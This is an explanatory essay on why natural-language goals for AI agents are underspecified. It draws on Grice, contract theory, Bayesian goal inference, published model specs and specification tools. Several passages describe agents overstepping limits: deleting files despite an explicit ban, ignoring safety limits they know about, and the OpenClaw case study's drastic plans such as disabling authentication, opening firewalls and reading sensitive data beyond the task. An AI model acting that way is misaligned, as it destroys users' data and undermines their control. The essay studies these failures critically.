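# Why it is hard to give AI agents goals in words: underspecified requests, late changes of mind and the gap between intent and action

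## Giving an AI agent a goal in words

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by calling tools. Tools are programs that read or change things outside the model, for example by listing a folder, editing a file, running a command or sending an email. People tell agents what to do by typing in ordinary language. The instruction is what the person types, and the intent is what they want done, including anything the instruction leaves out. The two rarely match exactly, and a mismatch can do more harm with an agent than with a chatbot. A user can ignore a chatbot's mistaken reply, but an agent may have deleted files or sent messages before anyone notices the misunderstanding.

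### How an agent works

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) point out in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that it becomes an agent only when the software around it, called the harness, supplies at least a memory, to carry information from one call of the model to the next, and tools to act with. The harness assembles the model's input, runs the tool calls the model generates, and holds the rules on which actions need a person's approval. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) reduces it to four parts that operate while the task runs: a loop, an interface to tools, management of what enters and leaves the model's context, and controls such as limits and checks.

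*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness adds the user's message to a longer text, the prompt, and sends the prompt to the model. The model answers either with a message for the user or with a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a directory. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times. The agent stops when the model answers with a message and requests no further tool call.

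The user's sentence is a small part of what the model reads. Codex first gives the model descriptions of the tools, the folders the agent may write to, guidance on when to ask for permission, any standing instructions on file, and the current directory. When the conversation grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, so late in a long task the model may be working from a condensed version of what the user typed.

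The loop itself also doesn't compare the result with what the user intended. It ends when the model writes something like a report that the job is done (or, Bolin notes, a follow-up question). Many harnesses run tests and other checks, but these cover only what somebody thought to write down.

The harness strongly affects how an agent behaves. Gertler and colleagues cite a benchmark of 50 programming tasks on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. They also distinguish between two ways to set limits, standing instructions and permission rules. The model reads an instruction such as "never delete finance files" and will probably act on it, whereas software enforces a permission rule that blocks the delete command, however the model interprets the instruction.

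### Buttons, forms and programs

Older ways of operating a computer leave much less room for ambiguity, because a designer has already decided what the user can do. A file manager has separate commands for deleting and archiving files, so the user has to choose between them. A form that requires a cut-off date makes the user think of one. Programming is stricter still, since the programmer has to write out the condition in full before anything runs.

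*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) traces the same change within AI. In classical planning, an older branch of AI, the user states a goal as a set of logical conditions that must hold at the end. This is precise, but most people find it unnatural. Voice assistants accepted ordinary speech ("Set an alarm clock for 8 am tomorrow"), but matched each request to one of a limited set of "skills" and did not adjust to what happened next. Users of a modern agent can ask for something much larger, and the agent works out the steps and revises them as results come in. No designer foresaw those particular steps, so nobody built the box where the user would have entered the missing date.

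### One sentence and its gaps

Suppose someone writes to an agent that has access to an organisation's files and email: "Clear out the old reports in the shared folder and tell the team." A colleague of ten years might do this without asking anything, but for anyone else the request leaves a lot open. It helps to sort the gaps by the kind of information that is missing. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses four kinds, based on where agents went wrong on 33 office tasks in a simulated software company. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should ask questions, uses the same four.

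| Kind of information | What it settles | What the example leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The result wanted, and what counts as finished | Delete the reports or archive them? Does the team need a short notice or a list of what went? |
| Input | Which files, data or systems to use | Which shared folder, if there are several? Which files are reports, and which of those are old? |
| Context | Background needed to read the words correctly | Which team? By email or in chat? |
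| Constraint | Limits on how to do the work, above all what the agent may not do | Which reports must stay? May the agent do anything it cannot undo? |

These categories overlap. "Old" picks out the files to work on, which makes it input information, but Pu and colleagues put missing thresholds and filters under constraint, so a missing cut-off date would go there. The label matters little, but one study's count of "constraint" failures may include cases that another study puts in a different category.

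The gaps also multiply. If "old" has three possible readings (more than two years old, replaced by a newer version, or left over from a finished project), and "clear out" and "the team" have two each, the sentence can describe twelve different jobs, even before counting exceptions. Some wrong guesses do far more harm than others. If the agent archives reports that the user wanted deleted, the user is mildly annoyed and deletes them. If it deletes reports that the user wanted archived, it may destroy the only copy. The agent also can't tell what the user wants from what it is technically able to do. The harness may let it delete every file in the folder when the request authorized it to act on only a few dozen.

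An instruction that fails to settle something the agent needs to know is underspecified. This can happen through ambiguity, where the wording is there but allows more than one reasonable reading, as with "clear out". It can also happen through missing information, where the requirement does not appear at all, as with the reports that must stay. (Pu and colleagues reserve the word "underspecification" for missing information and call the other "semantic ambiguity".)

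Missing information can be the harder of the two to notice, because an instruction with a piece missing may still look complete. Pu and colleagues give the example of a request to find all users between the ages of 18 and 34. Without the ages, it becomes a request to find all users, which is a good instruction for a different task, and nothing in it would prompt a careful reader to ask about age. Similarly, a reader couldn't tell from the sentence about the shared folder that the auditors will want the 2023 accounts in March.

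### Four failures with the same result

Suppose the agent has finished and the user is dismayed that the finance reports are gone. This could have happened in at least four ways.

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to clear out some files, and it deletes finance reports the user wanted to keep. The user may never have said that the finance reports had to stay. The user may have meant "archive" by "clear out", while the agent took it to mean "delete". The user may have written "leave the finance ones" ten minutes into the work, after the agent had already deleted them. Or the user may have written "do not touch anything from finance" at the very start, and the agent deleted the files even though that instruction was in its prompt.

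Omission, ambiguity and a change of mind are problems of specification, because the agent had no settled statement of what the user wanted when it acted. The ban on touching finance files is a different problem, because the user stated the limit and the agent ignored it. A change of mind can also become this kind of problem if the agent reads the new message and keeps deleting. A question before the first deletion would have protected the user who meant "archive", but it would have done little for the user whose ban was ignored, who needed a permission rule that blocked the deletion.

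People who write about agents do not always distinguish between misunderstanding a goal and failing to carry it out. In an invented example from Bansal and colleagues, a user explicitly forbids sharing some sensitive personal data, and the agent puts it in a shared document or public database. They use the example to show how hard it is to convey preferences, and draw a lesson about "accurate constraint communication", but the user communicated the constraint quite well. In a real example from 2024, they asked two chatbots for recent papers citing an earlier one. One returned links to the earlier paper itself, and the other found two papers out of a few hundred. They describe both as misunderstanding the goal and suggest that the user could refine the request. That may help, but the request already seems clear enough, and finding two papers out of hundreds looks more like a poor search than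 a misunderstanding.

Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose a note in the folder reads "finance: keep for seven years" and the agent never opened it. The instruction didn't mention this limit, so this counts as missing information. But the agent could have found the limit by looking, and a human assistant who made the same mistake would get some of the blame.

Evidence about agents therefore has to be read carefully to see which of the four failures it captures. An experimenter who deletes a phrase from an instruction and watches the agent fail has measured the effect of an omission. But a user's complaint that the agent "didn't do what I asked" could refer to any of the four, as could an incident report that describes only the damage. Telling them apart usually requires the full record of the session, showing the user's messages and the agent's actions in order.

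### The gap before agents

People had trouble getting computers to do what they wanted long before there were agents, and some tried ordinary language early on. Around 1970, Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT, a program that took typed English orders for a simulated robot arm and a table of toy blocks. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) includes a long session with the program, parts of which illustrate the gaps described above. When the user told it to grasp "the pyramid" in a scene with three, the program replied that it did not understand which one. A few exchanges later it accepted the same phrase, choosing the pyramid that had just come up in the conversation. When asked what was "on top of" some cubes, it had the user choose between two meanings, directly on the surface or anywhere above. Elsewhere it stated what it assumed the word "it" referred to and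 carried on.

This worked because Winograd had chosen "a tiny bit of the world to talk about". The program held a complete list of the objects on the table, so it could count the pyramids and find that there were three. An agent working in a shared folder has no such list of the possible meanings of "old". Winograd knew that ordinary talk depends on the listener to fill in what the speaker leaves out. If Sam and Bill wanted to take the girls to the movies but "they" had no money, a reader can tell who "they" are only by knowing who was expected to pay. The demonstration was also narrower than the published dialogue suggests. In a 1991 interview, Winograd recalled working through the dialogue line by line, without trying to produce something other people could use.

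In the 1980s, interface designers put much of their effort into screens where the user acts on pictures of things. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) explains the appeal of these screens using the "gulf of execution", the distance between a person's goals and how the system requires them to express those goals. A matching "gulf of evaluation" separates what the system shows from what the person needs to know to judge whether the goal has been met. Dragging a file into an archive narrows both gulfs, because the user performs the action instead of describing it, sees the file move, and can drag it back.

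Hutchins and colleagues acknowledged that direct manipulation has drawbacks. Descriptions work better for repetitive tasks and for actions on whole classes of things. For example, it is easier to say "every report from before 2023" than to drag four hundred icons. The researchers also saw a conflict between bringing an interface language close to what users have in mind and keeping it general, because a specialised language makes its own tasks easy but leaves others impossible. Language models have eased that conflict a great deal by letting people ask for almost anything in their own words.

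The gulf remains. On the 1985 account, the user and the system must between them supply the steps that connect an intention to the machine's operations. With an agent, the system supplies nearly all of them and has to guess where the instruction doesn't specify what to do. The user is also back to working through an intermediary, and may learn what happened to the folder only from the agent's closing message. Hutchins and colleagues also mention users who struggle to form an intention because they do not know the subject well enough, a difficulty that no interface can remove. Someone who has never considered which reports are old does not yet have an answer for the agent to discover.

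Johnson and Roberts wrote *Direct manipulation* as part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star, an early office computer with a graphical screen. They observed that direct manipulation encourages people to think of a system as a tool, while natural language encourages them to think of it as an assistant or coworker, and they wondered which users would come to prefer. Some software teams now have AI agents write all their code. Gertler and colleagues describe a group at OpenAI whose product had about a million lines of code, none written by hand, and was in internal use and outside testing by October 2026. Progress was slow at first because the group had underspecified the agent's working environment and the agent lacked the tools and internal structure it needed to pursue high-level goals.

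## Theory: why an instruction does not settle what to do

Even a careful writer would leave gaps in an instruction like "Clear out the old reports in the shared folder and tell the team." Philosophers of language, economists and AI researchers have each explained part of the reason. Their explanations cover different kinds of gap, which matters for guessing how much of the problem will go away as models improve.

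### What speakers leave to the listener

In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) distinguishes what a person says from what they mean by saying it. In one of his examples, someone standing by a stopped car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The driver takes this to mean that the garage may be open and have petrol to sell. The passer-by didn't say so, but mentioning the garage would be pointless unless the passer-by thought this was possible. Grice calls this kind of unstated content an implicature.

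The driver can draw this conclusion because he assumes that the passer-by is trying to help. Grice's "cooperative principle" holds that people are expected to say what the shared purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He spells it out in maxims under four headings:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
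- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

When a remark seems to break one of these maxims, the listener looks for an implied meaning that would make it cooperative. Grice admitted that he had framed the maxims around exchanging information, and that they needed widening to cover directing what other people do. In one of his practical examples, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, "rather than two or six". A user who delegates the shared folder likewise expects an agent to do what is needed and no more, and would consider reorganizing the new reports excessive.

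Much of the example sentence works this way. "Tell the team" does not specify what to tell them, but adding it would be odd unless the message was about the clear-out, and any decent language model infers that it is.

Grice lists what a listener needs to work out an implicature: the usual meaning of the words and what they refer to, the cooperative principle, the context, and other background knowledge. Finally, both people must have all of this available, and both must know or assume that they do. An agent knows the usual meanings and has more general knowledge than any colleague, but it often lacks the local background, such as the fact that last year's clear-out meant moving everything to an archive drive. The final condition can also fail without the user noticing. People explain things to a temp on the first day because they can see that the temp is new. An agent that writes like an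 experienced colleague gives no such cue, so the user may assume that it remembers a conversation it has no record of.

An agent can recover some missing background. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a research agent for the top papers by "Peter Clark", a name many authors share. The agent could ask which one the user means, or it could pick the one who works in the user's field or whom the user has cited before. It can make that choice because the user's field and past citations are on record somewhere it can look.

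Grice's account is weaker on missing information. On his definition, speakers implicate only what they expect the listener to be able to work out, so a user who never thought about the finance reports has implied nothing about them. Under the maxim of Quantity, a listener assumes that the speaker has given all the information required, and so takes silence about exceptions to mean that there are none. The same assumption that makes "tell the team" easy to follow would lead a cooperative reader to wrongly delete the finance reports.

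Implicatures can also be indefinite. Grice notes that several explanations may fit a remark equally well, and that the list of possible explanations may be open-ended. This is often harmless in conversation because the listener can leave the meaning vague, but an agent about to run a command has to choose one explanation.

A user who foresees an unwanted reading can cancel it by adding, for example, "but don't delete anything". People often don't foresee it, and Grice explains why by comparing information to money. The giver often does not know what the recipient will want to use it for, and so cannot identify the further questions that will come up.

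### Why contracts leave things out

Lawyers have long dealt with questions that nobody foresaw. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the design of AI systems with the economics of hiring someone to act on one's behalf. Ideally, the two sides would sign a "complete contingent contract", which sets out what the hired person receives for every action in every possible state of the world, but nobody writes these. Even a contract that looks complete, such as "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200", doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

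The two researchers were writing about reward functions, the formulas that score outcomes for an AI system as it learns. They argue that designers will routinely get these wrong for the same reasons that contracts stay incomplete. Those reasons apply at least as well to a typed instruction, because people put far less work into writing one.

| Why a contract is incomplete | The same reason in the shared folder |
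|---|---|
| The parties cannot think of every circumstance | The user forgot that the auditors are coming in March |
| Thinking and drafting cost effort | Listing every report to keep would take longer than doing the job by hand |
| Some conditions are impossible to describe unambiguously or to verify | The user wants to keep "anything still useful" |
| The parties expect to renegotiate once they know more | The user means to see what is in there first |

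The last row describes a choice rather than a shortcoming. Economists have studied cases where a complete contract is feasible but unwise, because it would commit the parties before they had the relevant information. A short instruction can be sensible for the same reason, provided the agent gives the user a chance to renegotiate before doing anything final. Economists also describe strategic reasons for leaving a contract incomplete, such as not mentioning a contingency because raising it would reveal something to the other party. These reasons apply less well to instructions for an assistant, because a user has little to gain by outwitting it.

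Contracts work anyway because the written terms are only part of them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a well-known example of a robot whose designer rewards it for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward function contains nothing about vases. A human worker would walk around the vase even if her contract didn't mention it, because custom, and ultimately the courts, supply implied terms. She knows she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she broke it, and she would probably feel bad about it. The employer knows this too, and so can hire her without listing everything she shouldn't break.

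The researchers think the machine needs to be able to work out how the people around it would judge an action. They think giving it a list of norms is as hopeless as writing the complete contract. For example, if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred to those same patients, in which case they may care very much.

That predates language-model agents, and part of it is out of date. The robot knew nothing about vases, but a current model has learned from a vast amount of writing about vases, office manners and bookkeeping. It will answer sensibly if someone asks whether a company should keep its old accounts. Machines now have much of the knowledge that lets people fill gaps, but they do not face the same consequences. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought that fines and lost reputation would be difficult to transfer to AI, and suggested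 building a counterpart to guilt, a loss that the system assigns to any action it predicts people would condemn. Training may produce something similar, but only observing what agents do can show how reliable it is. Courts also fill gaps after the event, but they usually award money, which cannot restore a file if the agent has deleted the only copy.

Norms don't settle every case either. Custom may favour keeping accounts, but it doesn't determine whether the 2022 strategy draft is still wanted. Economists ask who has the right to decide in cases the contract doesn't cover. One model that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss distinguishes formal authority, the right to make the choice, from real authority, the capacity to make it in practice. A user who reads only the agent's closing message has formal authority over the folder but little real authority. A permission rule that holds each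 deletion until the user has seen the list restores some of that real authority.

The same literature warns about tasks in which only one part is easy to measure. Rewarding mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to mislead customers about which repairs they need. The request "get coffee" also combines two tasks, getting the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. In agents, one part can suffer much more than the other. In the experiments of *AM-Bench* (2026), blurring or removing constraints lowered task completion by 2.1 percentage points and compliance by 73.

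### Treating the words as evidence

Suppose the gaps are unavoidable. An agent still has to do something, and a line of AI research called assistance games tries to work out what. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, describe the standard setup. There are two players, a human and a robot. The human has a goal, the robot scores well only if that goal is met, and only the human knows what it is. The robot has to infer the goal from what the human does, which includes what the human says. Words in this setup are evidence about a hidden fact, and the robot updates its beliefs about that fact by Bayes' rule:

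P(goal | words) ∝ P(words | goal) × P(goal)

The last term, the prior, is how likely each goal was before the user typed anything. The middle term, the likelihood, is how likely a person with that goal would be to choose those words. Multiplying the two and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior, how likely each goal is once the agent has read the message.

"Clear out" could mean that someone wants old files archived or that they want them deleted. In this invented example, people in the office who have old files want them archived 60% of the time and deleted 40% of the time. They would write "clear out" 30% of the time when they want files archived and 50% of the time when they want them deleted.

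| | User wants archiving | User wants deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Likelihood of "clear out" | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Posterior (divided by 0.38) | about 0.47 | about 0.53 |

The wording now makes deletion the more likely reading, but deleting files by mistake is worse than archiving them by mistake. Suppose the loss is 100 if the agent deletes files the user wanted archived, and 5 if it archives files the user wanted deleted. If the agent deletes, the expected loss is 0.474 × 100, or about 47.4. If it archives, the expected loss is 0.526 × 5, or about 2.6. Archiving is therefore much better, even though the user more likely wanted the files deleted.

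The margin doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. With these costs, the agent would have to be more than 95% sure that the user wanted deletion before deleting became the better choice. To get there from the same prior, the user would have to choose words that are 30 times as likely from someone who wants deletion as from someone who wants archiving. "Clear out" is less than twice as likely. Alternatively, a wrong archiving would have to cost more than 90, as it might if the reports held personal data that the organisation was legally bound to erase. (The 2.6 is also the most that a perfect answer to a question could save here, so asking is worthwhile only if the interruption costs less than that.)

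This corrects the idea that an agent should simply find the most likely meaning and act on it. To estimate the likelihoods, the agent has to know how this particular user talks, which is Grice's problem again. It also needs facts, such as whether the folder has a backup, to estimate the harm of a mistake. An agent that wrongly believes there is a backup might put the harm of a mistaken deletion at 5, and will then go ahead with the deletion.

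A deeper problem is that the calculation covers only the goals on the list. In the shared folder, the user actually wanted something like "delete the old reports except the finance ones", which is neither of the goals in the table. Under Bayes' rule, a goal that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the user types. The posteriors still add up to 1, so the total doesn't reveal that a goal is missing. Designers of assistance games have usually written the list of possible goals in advance, which is manageable for a toy problem but not for the range of requests in an office.

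Ma and colleagues drop that requirement. In an open-universe assistance game, the number of goals the human has isn't fixed beforehand, and the goals can change during the interaction. In their example, the user of a grocery agent starts with "buy cake ingredients". After more conversation, this becomes "buy vanilla cake ingredients for 12", and when the agent asks about other considerations, the user adds "don't buy dairy". Once an item is in the cart, buying it is no longer a goal.

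The GOOD method uses a language model to keep a running list of guesses about the user's goals. After each round of dialogue, the model proposes new sets of goals and drops any that have become implausible. In one version, it then compares the remaining sets in pairs to see which better fits the conversation. The program uses each set's wins and losses to estimate how often it would win and how uncertain that estimate is. Sets with a high enough estimate and low enough uncertainty go to the part of the system that chooses whether to act or keep talking.

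Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping and on household tasks in a simulated home, and both human and model judges preferred it to an agent that worked from the full conversation without tracking goals explicitly. This is encouraging, but the simulated users were language models playing people from written profiles, so their preferences were already in words before the agent asked about them. The scoring is also crude, because the formal reward is the number of goals satisfied. A cart that meets four goals and breaks "don't buy dairy" scores four out of five, even if the user is allergic to dairy. The costs in the archiving example are meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

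### Conditions on how to do the job

*When Convenience Becomes Risk* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act directly on a computer, by running commands or changing settings. It argues that people state the result they want far more precisely than the limits on how to get there. The agent has to fill in the rest before it can act. Even when the user's goal is innocent and no attacker is involved, the agent's plan can succeed and still have side effects the user would never have agreed to.

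Their case study used OpenClaw, an agent that works on the files and services of the machine it runs on. These are their three requests, with a contained and a more drastic way of meeting each:

| Request | Contained plan | Drastic plan |
|---|---|---|
| "Get this project running on my machine" | Set up a separate environment inside the project and ask before system-wide changes | Install packages globally and edit startup files |
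| "Make this app accessible to collaborators" | Open a temporary link that requires a login | Open the firewall, switch off authentication and leave a public address running |
| "Fix the deployment so it stops crashing" | Read the logs and roll back the one faulty setting | Delete stored data, overwrite configurations and loosen permissions |

Lu and colleagues sort the risky ways an agent can fill gaps in an instruction into six patterns: taking more privileges than the user meant to grant, reading sensitive material outside the task, making changes that outlast the task, exposing a service to more people, bringing in untrusted software, and making destructive repairs. They doubt that blocking individual commands is enough, because the agent still has to reach the goal and may find another way that is just as risky.

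The evidence for this is thin. Lu and colleagues ran OpenClaw mostly in dry runs, collecting its plans without executing them, and did not set out to measure how often it chose the drastic option. Much of their discussion concerns what an agent could do. When the prompt and files made it clear that the work belonged inside one project, OpenClaw's plans for setup and repair became narrower, but requests to share an app still led to plans for wider deployment and access. That makes sense, because sharing an app means opening it to others, and "collaborators" doesn't specify how widely.

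### What developers tell their models

The companies that build these models have to turn such considerations into guidance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI both publish long documents on how their models should behave and use these documents in training.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to attend to several layers of a request. The first is the user's immediate desires, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone asking for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content rewritten. The second is the user's final goals. A person fixing one bug wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them. The third is "background desiderata", standards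 so obvious to the user that they might not mention them even if asked, such as not switching to a different programming language. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation and ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a similar rule about respecting "the letter and spirit of instructions", and tells the model to consider plausible unstated goals. It is stricter about acting on them. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model may suggest what to write but must never message the colleague itself. OpenAI adds that agents should have an explicit scope of autonomy, meaning that the user and the assistant share an understanding of which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it has to pause. In one example, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London through a saved travel account.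 Before booking, the assistant lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, neither of which the user had mentioned.

When the user's goals are unclear, OpenAI tells the agent to minimize "expected irreversible costs", which is close to the calculation about the reports. An example about email extends this caution to a clear request. The user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete promotional messages from the last six months. Although the request explicitly says "deleting", the recommended reply proposes archiving the messages instead, and showing the user the list of newsletters first, because a mistake would be hard to undo.

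The two documents agree on most requests, and both would probably have the agent ask what "clear out" means. They could differ when one reading is more likely but not certain. Suppose the agent is 85% sure that the user wants deletion. Anthropic's advice to find the most plausible interpretation, taken by itself, favours deleting. OpenAI's rule favours archiving because, with the same costs as before, deleting has an expected cost of 15 and archiving has one of about 4. Anthropic also generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, on the grounds that rules fail in situations nobody foresaw, so it relies on something like implied terms. OpenAI puts more into explicit terms, including a suggested record of permitted tools, maximum cost and a time after which the agent must stop. It also uses implied terms, since it tells models to assume that a user's preferences resemble those of "an average,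 reasonable human being". That assumption works as a prior but will mislead when the user isn't average.

OpenAI revised its document in August 2026, but the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* does not mention the rules on interpreting instructions. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

### How much better inference would help

Someone who works with a good agent every day may find this argument exaggerated, because people give it short, sloppy requests and mostly get what they meant. Askell and colleagues draw on the same experience when they compare Claude to a senior professional who doesn't need a checklist. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of agents that run and deploy software, adds experimental support. It found that agents could usually cope with a vaguely worded intention when only one target fitted it,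 and that mistakes came mainly from instructions that left the target unclear.

This view is right about much of the theory. Most of what Grice describes is inference from ordinary meanings and general knowledge, and models are good at that and improving. The vase example is no longer much of a puzzle. Better models should also consider more possible goals, so they don't miss one like "delete everything except the finance reports", and be better at judging which mistakes would be serious.

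Even a perfect reader could not close some other gaps. Two users in identical offices might type the same sentence about the shared folder, when one has auditors coming in March and the other doesn't, and neither has told anyone. If both were equally likely to write that sentence, the likelihoods cancel out of Bayes' rule, and the agent is left with whatever it believed beforehand. However intelligent it is, the agent needs more evidence to tell the two users apart, such as a calendar entry or an answer to a question.

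An agent that reads the user's calendar and email for evidence about the auditors may avoid a bad deletion, but it may also commit what Lu and colleagues call sensitive-resource overreach. The user who didn't say which reports to keep probably also didn't say which mailboxes the agent could search.

An agent that correctly guesses what a user wants may still lack permission to do it. A bookkeeper, for example, may be right that the owner would want an old account closed but have no authority to close it. Contract lawyers face the same question of who decides when a contract doesn't cover a situation, and a more accurate guess about what someone wants doesn't answer it. OpenAI requires the agent to stay within the agreed scope and to ask for approval before going beyond it, even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest.

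An agent can also understand a limit and still break it, which is the subject of *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025). According to the paper's evaluation guidelines, users commonly state only the goal, and the agent is responsible for inferring the safety limits and keeping to them. Better inference helps the agent identify the limits. Failing to keep to them is closer to the case of the user who banned any change to the finance files and lost them anyway.

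Finally, the user may not yet have a goal to infer. Inference with Bayes' rule requires a goal that already exists, and a user may never have thought about what counts as old. A formal specification would force the user to choose a cut-off date, but they might reject that date after seeing the files. People often decide such things only once the work is under way. Ma and colleagues allow for this by letting goals form during the conversation, but their simulated shoppers had preferences that were written in advance. A real user may look at the agent's list of 40 old reports, notice one from 2019 that a new client has just asked about, and only then decide that age was the wrong test.

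## Attempts to turn intent into a specification a machine can check

Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of computer programming, thought people should be glad that formal notation forces them to be precise. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (Dijkstra, 1979), he argued against proposals to let people instruct computers in English or Dutch. His main point was that a formal text has to obey only a few simple rules, and these rules exclude nonsense that people can hardly avoid in ordinary language. For example, few readers would object that "Clear out the old reports" gives no date, but a delete command with an empty date field produces an error message.

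Dijkstra also doubted that plain language would save users any work. Communicating across an interface takes work, and in his experience changing the interface could easily add to the work on both sides. He pointed to the history of mathematics, which in his telling stalled in Greece because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and advanced in Europe once people like Descartes and Leibniz had designed symbols for it.

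He was too pessimistic in suspecting that computers programmed in ordinary language would be as hard to make as to use, since many people now use them every day. His point about nonsense still holds, but formal notation only catches instructions that are malformed, not ones that are mistaken. "Delete every report last edited before 1 January 2024" is precise, but following it could still destroy the 2023 accounts that the auditors want in March.

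One objection to Dijkstra is that most people can't write formal specifications, and those who can usually won't. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that formal descriptions of two earlier software systems took months to write, even for specialists. Someone who hands a folder to an agent to save ten minutes will not spend an hour writing a specification. Some programmers instead use "vibe coding", in which they describe what they want and accept the generated code with little or no review.

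### Having the machine draft the specification

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) proposes a way around this. The user keeps writing ordinary language, and an AI system translates it into specifications, statements about the program that software can check. These range from single examples to complete descriptions:

| Specification | What it contains | What software does with it |
|---|---|---|
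| Test | One input and the output it should give | Runs the program on that input |
| Code contract | A condition on the program's behaviour, such as "no number appears twice in the result" | Checks the condition each time the program runs |
| Logical contract | Conditions in a language designed for proofs, such as Dafny or Verus | Tries to prove that they hold for every possible input |
| Domain-specific language | A complete description in a notation for one type of task | Generates the program from the description |

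A test covers only one case, but anyone can read it. A complete specification gives a much stronger guarantee but takes far more effort to get right. In one project that Lahiri describes, agents translated the published standards for 20 network formats into a specialised language, from which software generated provably correct programs to read those formats. Unlike typed requests, though, such standards are written to be precise.

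Lahiri's example of an ambiguous request is a function that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, or dropping every number that appears more than once. A tool can find out which one the user meant:

1. It generates a program for each reading.
2. It runs both programs on various inputs. On [1, 2, 3] they both return [1, 2, 3], so that input is no help. On [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one returns [1, 2, 3, 4] and the other returns [1, 3, 4].
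3. It shows the user the second input with one of the two outputs, and asks whether that output is right.
4. It discards the program that gave the wrong output. It keeps the test, so that a later change to the code can't bring back the wrong reading unnoticed.

The user judges a short list of numbers and doesn't have to read any code. TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped build, works this way. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-generated code they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but that is a big effect for the effort of approving a few tests.

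The same method would suit the shared folder. An agent could list the files that each reading of "old" would remove, and ask only about files that appear on some lists but not others, such as a 2022 draft from a project that is still running. Like the Bayesian calculation, however, the method covers only the readings the agent has generated, so if all of them would remove the 2023 accounts, the agent won't ask about those files. Lahiri adds that generating enough candidates takes a lot of computation for larger tasks.

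A test also specifies the output for only one input, so covering the rest requires a general condition. For the reading that removes every copy of a repeated number, Lahiri's condition is that every number in the result must appear exactly once in the input, and every number that appears exactly once in the input must be in the result. This correctly rejects [1, 2, 3, 4], but it also accepts [4, 3, 1], which is in a different order, and [1, 1, 3, 4], which contains a duplicate.

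### Only the user can say whether the specification is right

Software can check a program against a specification, but according to Lahiri, the user is the only "oracle" for whether the specification itself is correct. A proof shows that the program matches the specification, so if the specification doesn't capture what the user meant, the wrong program can be proved correct. The gap between intent and program therefore becomes a gap between intent and specification.

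That is an improvement if people can check the specification more easily than the program, but even experts can miss flaws in a specification. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4 wrote for a function to find the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. An automated check found the flaw. Such checks alter a correct output and test whether the specification rejects the altered version, so they still need correct outputs to start from.

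*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions. For each problem, the agent had to write one condition that defines the valid inputs and another that defines the correct outputs, both in Verus, a tool for proving things about programs written in Rust. The agent could test its drafts on three sample cases, and had $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem.

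Each condition can be too strict or too loose, so the benchmark has four sets of hidden tests. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate them with an easier problem, which is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 if the number isn't there:

- **Inputs, too strict:** the condition requires each number to be larger than the one before, and so rejects a valid list with repeats.
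- **Inputs, too loose:** the condition checks only the length of the list, and so accepts an unsorted one.
- **Outputs, too strict:** the condition doesn't allow −1, and so rejects the right answer when the number is missing.
- **Outputs, too loose:** the condition accepts any position where the number occurs, even if it isn't the first.

(The vocabulary in this field is treacherous. Lahiri calls a specification "sound" if it doesn't reject correct behaviour, while Agarwal and colleagues call that "complete" and use "sound" for the opposite virtue.)

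Most of the tests for looseness came from "hacks", inputs that competitors had written to break one another's solutions. The researchers also extended Verus so that they could run a specification on a concrete case and see whether the specification accepted it. They therefore didn't need an expert's model answer or another AI system's opinion.

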